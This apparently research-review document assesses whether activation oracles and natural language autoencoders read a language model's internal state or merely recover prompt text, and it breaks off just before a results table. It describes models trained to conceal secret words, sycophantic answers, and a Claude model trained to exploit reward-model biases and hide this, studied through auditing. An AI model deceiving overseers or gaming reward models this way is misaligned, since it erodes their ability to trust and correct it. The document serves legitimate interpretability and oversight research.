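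If a tool has limited computing power, the activation can save it work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. An encrypted message has the same Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the original, but only the original is any use to a reader who can't break the code. To measure the difference, they fix a set V of predictors that the reader can use, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error (measured as −log of the probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X. The usable information is the drop in error that comes from seeing X:

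I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Unlike Shannon information, the information a reader can use may grow when someone processes the data, such as by decrypting a message. A language model's layers can likewise make the information in a prompt easier to use. A hard sum determines its answer, but an activation that contains the answer is much more useful to a reader who can't do the sum. Whether a question tests for this gain depends on the reader. Llama can already get from "Paella" to "Spain" in one step, so it gains very little when the target model does that step first.

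Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply to Pimentel and colleagues on these grounds, arguing that the goal of probing was never to estimate Shannon information. They also propose a better way to use a baseline. Researchers usually score a probe on the activations, score another on the baseline, and subtract. This undervalues activations that contain only what the baseline lacks. Hewitt's team gives the probe both:

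added value = score(baseline + activations) − score(baseline + zeros)

On parts of speech, ELMo's second layer scored 0.04 bits lower than its first under the usual subtraction. The new measure halved the gap, because much of the information the second layer had lost was already available from the words themselves.

Li and colleagues make the usual comparison, between a system given activations and one given text. Two systems that each score 0.64 may answer different questions correctly. A more direct test of whether the activations add anything a verbalizer can use would give one verbalizer the prompt and the activations, and another the prompt with blanks in place of the activations.

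### Inversion as a measurement

Recovering the input is a shortcut only when a tool claims to report something else. It can also be a reasonable way to find out which parts of the input a layer has kept. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) does this by looking for the range of inputs that produce nearly the same activation as the original. If the original is "John is a doctor" and the range includes "Mary is a doctor" but not "John hates apples", the activation probably encodes the profession and not the name.

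The researchers train a language model to generate these inputs from the activation. In early experiments it tended to memorise the exact prompt behind each activation, so they added random noise to the activations during training. The theorem about unique activations does not rule out this method, because it concerns exact values, and the noise makes prompts with very similar activations hard to tell apart. To test a hypothesis, the researchers define a feature f, such as the profession mentioned, and compute the feature consistency rate, the average probability that a generated input has the same value of f as the original.

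They checked the method on a task where earlier research had already worked out much of the circuit. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The attention step in each layer of the model has 12 parts, called heads. The earlier research had identified the five heads with the highest consistency rates for the correct name as heads that move names to the end of the sentence. Heads that encode the repeated name appeared in earlier layers, also as expected. This is better evidence than a high score on fact questions, because an independent analysis, based on interventions, had identified the same parts of the network.

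In another experiment, the prompt contained a few example translations and then a new word for Gemma 2 2B to translate. Information about the task, such as English to French, appeared in the attention outputs at around layer 13, while information about the new word became strong only from layer 16. Luo and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that copying an activation into another prompt transfers the task only if the activation comes from a narrow band of middle layers. They suggest that in later layers, information about the new word masks information about the task.

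The method works reliably only on inputs of up to a few dozen tokens, and someone still has to think of the features to test. It also defines every feature as a function of the input text, so it can show that a layer has kept the word "Lisbon". But if a model could be in two different states after reading the same sentence, each feature would have the same value in both.

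## Activation oracles tested on identical words with different internal states

A language model can be in different internal states at the same words if the text before them differs. For example, in a chain of thought containing the phrase "That means we only need to", the activation at "to" depends on all the earlier text, including whether the problem gives enough information to solve it. To test a tool, researchers can therefore keep a phrase fixed, change the text before it, and give the tool only the activations from the phrase. A tool that recovers only the words of the phrase will give the same answer both times.

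*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports tests of this kind on activation oracles, which are verbalizers fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about activations. The oracles mostly failed. Bauer and colleagues replied a few months later that some of the failures came from the scoring and from giving the oracles too few activations. Both sides agree that text inversion makes the results hard to interpret. The way researchers train the oracles helps explain why.

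### How researchers train an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, then a row of placeholder tokens (in practice, question marks), then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At layer 1 of the oracle, they add one of the target's activations at each placeholder. Write h for the oracle's own activation there and v for the target's. The new value is:

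h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the oracle's own activation. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to a twentieth of its length before it is added to h. This rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from many different layers, but it discards any information the length of v might have carried. LatentQA had overwritten h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at layer 1, the lengths grew about 100,000-fold during training.

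The training set has a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the researchers run the target on a web page or a chat, take one activation or several neighbouring ones, and train the oracle to output the words just before or after. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is negative. The remaining 64,000 come from LatentQA and ask about the target's system prompt.

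This mix gives the oracle a lot of practice at text inversion. In half of the word-prediction examples, the oracle has to produce the preceding words, which is text inversion by definition. In the other half, it has to predict the following words, but Bauer and colleagues point out that the continuation of a web page can be predicted mainly from the text so far, without knowing much about the model's reasoning. The answers to the other questions also follow from the text, sometimes with a little general knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two-thirds of the yes/no examples because text inversion solves many of these tasks when the oracle receives the whole sequence.

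Learning to predict neighbouring words also seems to help an oracle extract other information, so removing word prediction from its training would not be an easy fix. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples, one without word prediction and one where it made up 60%. The oracle trained with word prediction did better on most of their tests, although it had seen fewer questions and answers.

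Anthropic's summary of the work adds that training can encourage an oracle to draw its own conclusions. An oracle trained to guess demographics might answer that a user is Irish, based on clues that the target model never combined.

### Neutral phrases after complete and incomplete problems

Jakkli and colleagues used the public oracle for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. For their missing-information test, they wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version says that a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the other gives only its floor area, 250 square metres. Qwen's reasoning about the incomplete problems shows obvious confusion. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases from the reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear with either version. They then asked the oracle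 whether the model was missing information.

| Problem | Words at the position tested | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | from Qwen's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | from Qwen's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete problem's reasoning | 57% |

In the third row, Qwen was still working on the incomplete problem, but the researchers had inserted the exact words from its reasoning about the complete one. The oracle gave the same classification as for the complete problem in 53 of 54 cases. Its higher rate in the second row therefore probably came from the words at that position rather than from Qwen's confusion. Without the third row, the oracle would have looked fairly sensitive to that confusion, though prone to false alarms.

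The oracle also almost never identified what was missing. Its score is 0 out of 54 in the body of the post and 1 out of 54 in the summary at the top.

It is less clear whether the activations contained the answer. Qwen's reasoning was confused before and after the inserted phrase, "That means we only need to", but the model may not have represented the missing dimensions strongly while processing those words. The phrase also came from reasoning that was going well. A probe trained to separate the two conditions could have shown whether the activations contained this information, but Jakkli and colleagues reported a probe only for a different task. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the missing-information task may be impossible for an oracle.

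A pass would also have been ambiguous, because an activation determines all the text before it. A powerful enough oracle could recover the original problem from the neutral phrase and spot the gap on its own. The test rules out recovering nearby words, but not recovering the whole prompt. This oracle showed no sign of doing either.

### Why a model goes back on its reasoning

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and reconsider, which researchers call backtracking. In one example from Jakkli and colleagues, Qwen gave −4006 as its final result and then wrote that it should verify the last step. The oracle received only the activations over "-4006." and was asked whether Qwen was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what.

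A language model flagged about 2,300 such turns in Qwen's solutions to arithmetic problems, and the researchers chose turns where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They counted an answer only if it was both correct and specific, because oracles often give answers that fit almost anything. Generic answers, such as "the model is uncertain about its calculations", made up 49.4% of a separate set of 77 answers about problems in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects.

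Roughly 230 of the answers about backtracking, or 10%, were correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or roughly 5%.

Those 100 answers may reflect something the oracle read from Qwen's state, but some are probably lucky guesses. There are few plausible reasons to recheck a sum, and the oracle had several chances to name the right one because it answered three questions about each turn, using up to three selections of activations. Giving the oracle activations from a different problem and counting how many answers still fit could help estimate the number of lucky guesses, but Jakkli and colleagues reported no such control.

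Jakkli and colleagues ran two other text-only baselines on 181 cases. Given only the words at the tested position, a language model got none right. Given the user's prompt as well, it got 51 right. They conclude that the oracle outperforms both baselines. But 51 out of 181 is 28%, and the oracle's overall rate was 10%, so the oracle beat the second baseline only if it did much better on those 181 cases than it did overall.

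A further experiment changed the reason for backtracking but kept the tested words the same. The researchers edited the earlier reasoning in cases that the oracle had answered correctly. In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the edited version checked the last digit instead. Both continued with ". Wait,", and the oracle received activations from those tokens. For the original, it answered that the assistant was exploring algebraic identities. For the edited version, it answered that the model was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

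The oracle may have taken this apparently correct answer from the edited text, which contained the phrase "units digit" just before ". Wait,". Many edits stopped Qwen from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason, which left only 15 usable cases. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, each time by restating a keyword from just before the tested words. In five it kept its answer, and in two it changed to a wrong one.

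The eight correct updates show that the oracle was using the activations, since the tokens at the tested position were identical and could not have revealed the change. It is harder to tell whether the oracle was describing the model's state or paraphrasing the last sentence. A model that has just checked the units digit will often backtrack because of the units digit, so both answers would contain the same keyword. In the missing-information test, the relevant words were much further back, and the oracle's answers hardly changed. Together, the two experiments suggest that this oracle mostly recovers recent text.

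### Sycophancy and arithmetic

Sycophancy is the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. Jakkli and colleagues took moral dilemmas from the Scruples dataset and kept about 200 where Qwen reliably switched from answer A to answer B when they added a hint that the user preferred B. With the hint, Qwen's chain of thought argued for B without mentioning the user's preference. The researchers tested the oracle on 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without, asking questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

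They measured the oracle's performance by AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how reliably sycophantic responses score higher than honest ones, with 0.5 being chance. The oracle had an AUC of 0.60 when given activations from Qwen's full response, and showed little signal at most other positions. The post's summary gives a figure of about 0.55, but the body uses that number for a different task, predicting from the tokens just before the response whether Qwen would answer A or B.

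A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, so the oracle may have missed information in them. The researchers warn that this score is likely an overestimate because they tested the probe on its own training data. The probe could also have learned to detect the answer instead of the user's influence on it, since the responses with the hint all favoured B and those without it favoured A.

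The arithmetic result is much clearer. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen a calculation, stopped it from writing out any reasoning, and asked the oracle what number the model was about to produce. The oracle always answered one question with "the number 10", though the correct answers to the calculations were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. It usually answered a second question with "value of 12", and once with 123456789. It gave the same kind of made-up number even for 1 + 1. Qwen may have got some of the harder calculations wrong, but that hardly matters when the oracle's answer doesn't depend on the problem. Jakkli and colleagues add that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible outputs, which they did not check.

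On a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. Text inversion can't explain failures like this, because an oracle that had recovered the nearby text would at least have mentioned ice.

### Where the oracles did better

The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model write 15 questions about backtracking, each with four possible answers. The oracle got 66% right, compared with 47% for a language model that received only the words at the tested position, a difference of about three questions.

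A much larger experiment supports the idea that a list of possible answers helps. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples each, on naming a word that the target model had learned to keep secret. Scoring each of 20 candidate words, instead of letting the oracle write freely, raised accuracy from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% for Gemma 2 9B. In free text, the oracles had given generic words such as "secret" in place of the right answer. An oracle can therefore extract more from the activations than its written answer shows, which may also explain some of the poor results on open questions.

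The oracle also predicted words in Qwen's chain of thought better than a language model that saw only the words at the tested position. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct words, was 0.38 for the next words and 0.45 for the previous ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for the text-only model. The oracle's advantage was larger for the previous words, as expected from its training.

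The most impressive positive result came from steering, in which researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations as it writes. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen with a vector for pirates. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen wrote in full pirate dialect. At 0.15, its reply to a question about its day was nearly identical to the normal one, and a language model that read it found no changes. But the oracle's descriptions included "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean".

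The words here were almost the same, but the researchers had changed the model's internal state themselves, so they knew exactly how it differed. An oracle that only recovered the text would not have mentioned the sea. This was still an easy case, because the researchers added a single concept directly to the activations that the oracle received. The oracle's training data also included pirates, as Karvonen and colleagues give a pirate persona as an example of its system prompts. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret has a similar effect to steering, which would help explain why oracles do well on such models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a standard oracle often recovers the secret word even when the model is writing uninformative text.

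### The dispute over accuracy, AUC and context length

Bauer and colleagues argue that the near-chance result on sycophancy is largely an artefact of how one scores yes/no answers. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. If half of the responses are sycophantic, an oracle that always answers "No" has an accuracy of 0.50. But the oracle also assigns a score to each possible next token, and the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" may still vary with the activations. Write s for the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. Then:

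AUC = P(s for a sycophantic response > s for an honest response)

with ties counting as half. Suppose two sycophantic responses have s = −1 and −2, while two honest ones have s = −3 and −4. All four values are negative, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right half the time. Yet both sycophantic responses rank above both honest ones, so the AUC is 1. On their own sycophancy task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They also found that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question could shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stayed fairly stable.

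This is good advice about scoring, but it doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had already reported an AUC of 0.60. A uniform bias toward "No" lowers every s by the same amount, which leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The objection would still apply if they had calculated AUC from the oracle's written answers instead of its token scores, but they don't specify this in their post. With only two possible values, AUC is the average of the accuracies on sycophantic and honest responses, so an oracle that always answers "No" also gets an AUC of 0.50.

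The two results may not conflict. If each of the 20 prompts in the original test supplied one response, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.13, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance and 0.83. The experiments also used different models and data. Jakkli and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and chains of thought that never mentioned the user's preference, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and describe no such restriction. If some of their chains of thought mentioned what the user wanted, an oracle could detect sycophancy by recovering that text. Bauer and colleagues are more cautious in the forum version of their reply, where they call the "No" habit "part of the problem".

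The habit doesn't explain the missing-information result either, even though the forum version also mentions that task, because the oracle reported missing information more often than not in all three conditions. But a related objection does apply, since the 53 matching classifications show only that the oracle's answers fell on the same side of the threshold. Its score could still have been slightly higher for the incomplete problem in every pair. Rerunning the test with AUC would settle whether it was.

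An AUC of 0.83 is also hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides one for a group of related tasks. It follows Bauer and colleagues' design for sycophancy, with 1,500 cases and a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. It also adds four other evaluations, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Across the five, an activation oracle had an average AUC of 0.796, while a more capable language model that saw only the transcripts averaged 0.828. This oracle was trained differently from Karvonen and colleagues' original, and it could have outperformed the text-only model on sycophancy despite its lower average. Still, the results show that a model can reach a high AUC on such tasks without access to activations.

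The same paper's best method, which scored 0.907, was to train Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers, but without access to Qwen's internals, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Qwen's internal state may therefore contain useful information that the activation oracle failed to extract.

Bauer and colleagues also object that an oracle needs more activations to explain why a model backtracks, because the relevant information is spread over many tokens. They tested this on Qwen3-8B and scored the correctness of each answer out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with only the final activation, 1.54 with activations from 5 tokens, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. At 20 tokens it roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and at 50 it did better.

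This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from a handful of tokens that oracles can't explain backtracking. But Jakkli and colleagues used so few tokens partly to limit how much nearby text the oracle could recover. Fifty activations contain more of the model's state, but they also make the 50 tokens of reasoning easier to recover. Either could explain the rise from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, which is still a low score. Beating the text-only baseline is better evidence, though that baseline was an ordinary Qwen3-8B with no training for the task.

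The wording of the question can matter as much as the number of activations. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 95% of Qwen's recommendations were to walk. Jo then gave the activations from the point where Qwen stated its answer to an oracle. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 when given the same activations and asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" Some of the failures that Jakkli and colleagues found with open questions may therefore be due to phrasing.

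Jo also used activations from just before Qwen stated its answer, and the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases. It usually answered "drive" on unrelated texts, so "walk" was not its default answer. It also didn't simply repeat the words at the tested position, because it answered "walk" in five of the eight cases where those words included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". Jo concludes that text recovery can't explain the results.

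The oracle may instead have answered the question itself. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always recommends walking, so if it recovered the car wash question from the activations and answered it, it would output "walk" even when the target was about to answer "drive". The oracle answered "walk" in five of the six cases where the target was about to answer "drive". Jo interprets these cases as a sign that Qwen leaned towards walking before switching to "drive", but the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

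For a more direct comparison, Bauer and colleagues trained a second model on the same task as the oracle, but gave it all the text up to the tested position instead of the activations. Like the text-only baseline for fact questions, this model could compute much the same activations from the text. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, they write, oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text, though they could still help to show what a particular activation contains or to audit a different model.

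## Models trained to hold information the tool cannot know

Researchers can rule out text inversion by training a fact into the target's weights, such as that a person named Alice Tavares came from Norway, while keeping it out of both the prompt and the tool. If the tool then outputs the fact, it either got it from the activations or guessed. Without this separation, a fact that came from the tool itself can be mistaken for one read from the target.

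### Asking an oracle what Qwen conceals

Qwen3 has learned facts about politically sensitive events in China, but it often denies them or refuses to discuss them. The team that tested oracles on neutral phrases also tried to extract these facts. They gave Qwen3 three requests, about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They passed Qwen3's activations to an oracle and asked the oracle what Qwen3 was hiding. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time.

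But the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the transcript without the activations, it did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, its answers contained more detail than the oracle's about what Qwen was leaving out. When the researchers ran the oracle without activations, it revealed censored information more readily than before, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen it sometimes did better than with the real activations.

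The researchers suspect that oracle training weakened the censorship, because it includes many questions about system prompts and model behaviour. The oracle's answers were still true of Qwen, but anyone could have obtained them by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen to be more forthcoming and then asking it.

### What the separation requires

For a reader who has the target's weights, an activation adds no Shannon information to the text. Planting different facts in different copies of a model gets around this. Suppose that researchers make three copies, train each to keep a different secret word Y, and give all three the same text x. A tool that doesn't know which copy it is examining faces this much uncertainty:

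H(Y | x) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

Recovering the text perfectly does nothing to reduce it. The activation h can reduce it, because it comes from one particular copy:

I(Y; h | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, h)

If the activation identifies the word with certainty, the last term is zero and the activation supplies all 1.58 bits.

The tool's own weights must not contain the answer, and the prompt should not make the answer easy to guess. The target model must also represent the answer in the activations that the tool receives. Researchers usually check that the target learned a fact by asking it a question, but a model that can name Maria Silva's favourite board game when asked may not represent the game every time it processes her name.

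### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. They invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and music genre. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, had not been trained on this material. They received questions about each attribute and activations from prompts that did not contain the answers.

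The dataset has three versions. In the plain version, the attributes fit the name, so a man called Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt and drink mint tea. The shuffled version redistributes the same attributes among the people, which might make him an Italian who likes jollof rice. In the fantasy version, both the people and their attributes are made up. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes for Llama, with a text-only baseline that had not learned about the people either:

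| Version | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the plain version, LIT got 72% of the countries right. The countries appeared only in the target's training data, but a person's name often suggests their country. On the shuffled version, LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. Li and colleagues also found that the verbalizers' answers about the shuffled target matched the original attributes, which this target had never learned, better than the shuffled ones it had learned. The verbalizers were apparently recovering the name and guessing the attributes from it.

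Patchscopes did better than LIT on the shuffled version, but mainly on sports (24%) and board games (27%). Li and colleagues attribute these scores to luck, because Patchscopes had many attempts at each question and there are few popular sports to guess from.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Verbalizers that draw only on their own knowledge should score zero. But the correct answers are invented words, so a verbalizer might also score zero because it can't produce a name it has never seen, even if it detects something about the person's country. A multiple-choice version would help to distinguish these two explanations.

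Li and colleagues next taught the verbalizer the fantasy personas, using a larger set of 200 people and at most 10 possible values for each attribute. The verbalizer could then answer some questions about the fine-tuned target, averaging 35% accuracy with Patchscopes and 24% with LIT. A linear probe trained on 160 of the people and tested on the other 40 averaged 25%.

Then they replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on the personas. Its activations could not contain the answers, so a verbalizer that relied on the activations should have done no better than chance. Patchscopes averaged 37% and LIT 27%, both slightly more than with the target that had learned the facts.

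Some of these answers were probably guesses. With 10 possible values, a verbalizer that has learned only the list of values will be right about one time in ten, and Patchscopes had many attempts. LIT had only one attempt and scored 27%, which suggests that it sometimes recovered a name from the activations and supplied the rest from its own training. In either case, the correct answers did not come from the target. An auditor using this verbalizer would have wrongly concluded that an ordinary Llama had learned these fictional people's biographies.

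### Activation oracles on the same task

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about activation oracles. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B on these texts. They then ran each fine-tuned model on "My name is" followed by a name, and gave all the activations to an oracle trained only on the original model.

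On the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%, and the choice of training data made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have absorbed the facts differently. They also trained the Claude oracle differently, updating all of its weights instead of adding a small set of new ones.

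This result is consistent with the zeros on the fantasy version, because Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version. They chose it because its answers are ordinary words that the oracle has already seen. The fairer comparison is with LIT's 4% on the original shuffled data. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were trained on kinds of data that LIT lacked, such as word prediction, and adding these improved the scores on open models.

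A score of 14% is low enough that guessing could account for a meaningful part of it. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing one of these values at random would be right 3–5% of the time. But shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is, so an oracle that always named a common sport would score higher than 3–5%. Giving the oracle the original model's activations for the same names would show how much of the 14% it could get without any information about the planted facts. The 35% score on Claude is further above what guessing would achieve.

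### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on models trained to withhold information. The best known are 20 models based on Gemma 2 9B that play a version of the game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "cloud", without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data, so each model has to infer it from the hints. The researchers prompted each model to reveal its word, which it refused to do, and asked the oracle for the word instead. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens.

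In two other tasks, the model concealed the user's gender or an extra instruction. The oracle beat the earlier interpretability methods on both, though only by 59% to 52% on the extra instruction. These tasks are weaker tests of whether the oracle reads activations. Gender had only two possible answers. The extra instruction was in the prompt, written in a standard encoding called base64, so a good enough oracle could recover the encoded text and decode it.

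On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than the best method that uses no activations. That method has the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is". It works because the model has learned not to reveal the secret in its own replies but may still reveal it when writing the user's part.

Karvonen and colleagues ran one further test in which the text could not supply the answer. They took models fine-tuned to give bad advice about, for example, money or medicine, and ran each one and its original on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Then they subtracted one activation from the other:

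d = h(x; θ_tuned) − h(x; θ_original)

θ stands for a model's weights. Because the text x is the same in both runs, subtracting the activations removes much of what they share and leaves mostly the effect of fine-tuning. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions of d to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which means it identified the subject but not that the advice was harmful. An earlier method that also used activation differences did equally well, and agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse.

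### One prompt and three different answers

The 21% score on secret words leaves some doubt, because an oracle asked for a secret word might guess a common one. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026) rule this out in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They made 12 models by fine-tuning each of four open models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.3 70B, to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied the verbalizers from natural language autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had trained on the original four models. The verbalizers had no further training, and they described each activation without being asked about a secret.

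All three versions of each model processed the same prompts, which contained none of the three secret words. The verbalizer's description included the version's own secret word at 12–25% of positions, depending on the model. It included one of the other two words at no more than 0.4% of positions in three of the four models, and at 2.8% in the fourth. At one token of a prompt given to Gemma 3 12B, the description mentioned the moon for one version, ships for another, and snow, ice and weather for the third.

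Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this result. A tool that recovered only the prompt would give the same description for all three versions, and the same verbalizer described all three. Only the activations differed, so the word must have come from them. The verbalizer rarely named the other two words, so few of its correct answers can be lucky guesses.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a verbalizer can read something other than text. On Llama, the secret word appeared in descriptions of 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the model's reply. But it was probably easy to find, because the fine-tuned model seems to represent "moon" almost all the time, like a model steered with a pirate vector. Finding out why a model abandoned a particular line of reasoning is a much harder task.

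### An audit by a copy of the suspect

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The list included harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

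An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, it had to show that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model puts chocolate in omelettes. In earlier work, agents had needed access to the training data, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder trained on it.

Agents with an autoencoder's verbalizer succeeded without that access. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbalizer's descriptions of the reply, and found the behaviour labelled as an instance of "known reward model biases". On some prompts the descriptions named the Oxford study. The autoencoder's training text included no documents about the study. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly generic text did not reliably help.

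But the autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already held implicit knowledge of the documents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In their interpretation, training the autoencoder brought out the suspect model's latent knowledge. The verbalizer could therefore have learned from the activations that the conversation was about recipes and supplied the rest from its own weights. Li and colleagues showed that this can happen, since their verbalizer described personas even when it was given an ordinary Llama's activations. The oracle that revealed more about censored topics without activations than with them raises the same concern.

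The effect of layer choice suggests that the activations did contribute. The autoencoder that worked read a layer just before the middle of the network. Others, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The choice of layer should have mattered less if the verbalizer's weights were the only source. The difference also fits earlier research that had found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle layer and none later on. But the researchers had chosen the middle layer because of that research, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

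Two swaps would help to settle the question. If an autoencoder that started as an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned the Oxford study when given the suspect's activations, the information must have come from those activations. If the autoencoder that started as the suspect mentioned the study when given an ordinary Haiku's activations, its own weights must have supplied at least some of the information. Torrielli and colleagues did the equivalent of the first swap for secret words, since their verbalizers predated the secrets.

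For an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, it may not matter much whether a fine-tuned copy of the model gets the information from the activation or already knows it. But if the copy already knows it, the audit is evidence that fine-tuning a copy can make it reveal hidden knowledge, and a simpler kind of fine-tuning might do that just as well. The audit is also weaker evidence about when the audited model uses its knowledge, because the copy could mention reward-model bias while describing an activation that doesn't represent it.

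The score also depended on how the researchers defined success. They found that the existing grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. These changes were reasonable, but they favour the kind of evidence the autoencoder produces. The autoencoder also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictitious study, many found the study almost immediately and the autoencoder gave them no advantage.

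### Pando

If a model will explain itself when asked, an agent with an interpretability tool may succeed just by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to control for this. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from 10 fields like its colour and horsepower. Each copy learned a different random rule that depends on one to four of these fields.

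The prompt shows all 10 fields but not which ones matter, so a tool that recovers the prompt gets no information about the rule. General knowledge about cars is little help because the rules are random.

A third of the models learned to give a true explanation after each decision, and another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that their rule ignores. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. An agent saw one model's decisions on 10 inputs and had to predict that model's decisions on 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool on the same 10 inputs, and others received the model's own explanation.

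Zhong and colleagues set out the logic as an inequality. Let D be the 10 decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve, then:

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The amount of information in the tool's output about the decision, beyond what the agent already has, limits how much the tool can improve accuracy. If that amount is 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, even a perfect tool adds nothing because its output contains no new information about the decision.

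These are the average accuracies on the held-out decisions, where random guessing would get about 50%:

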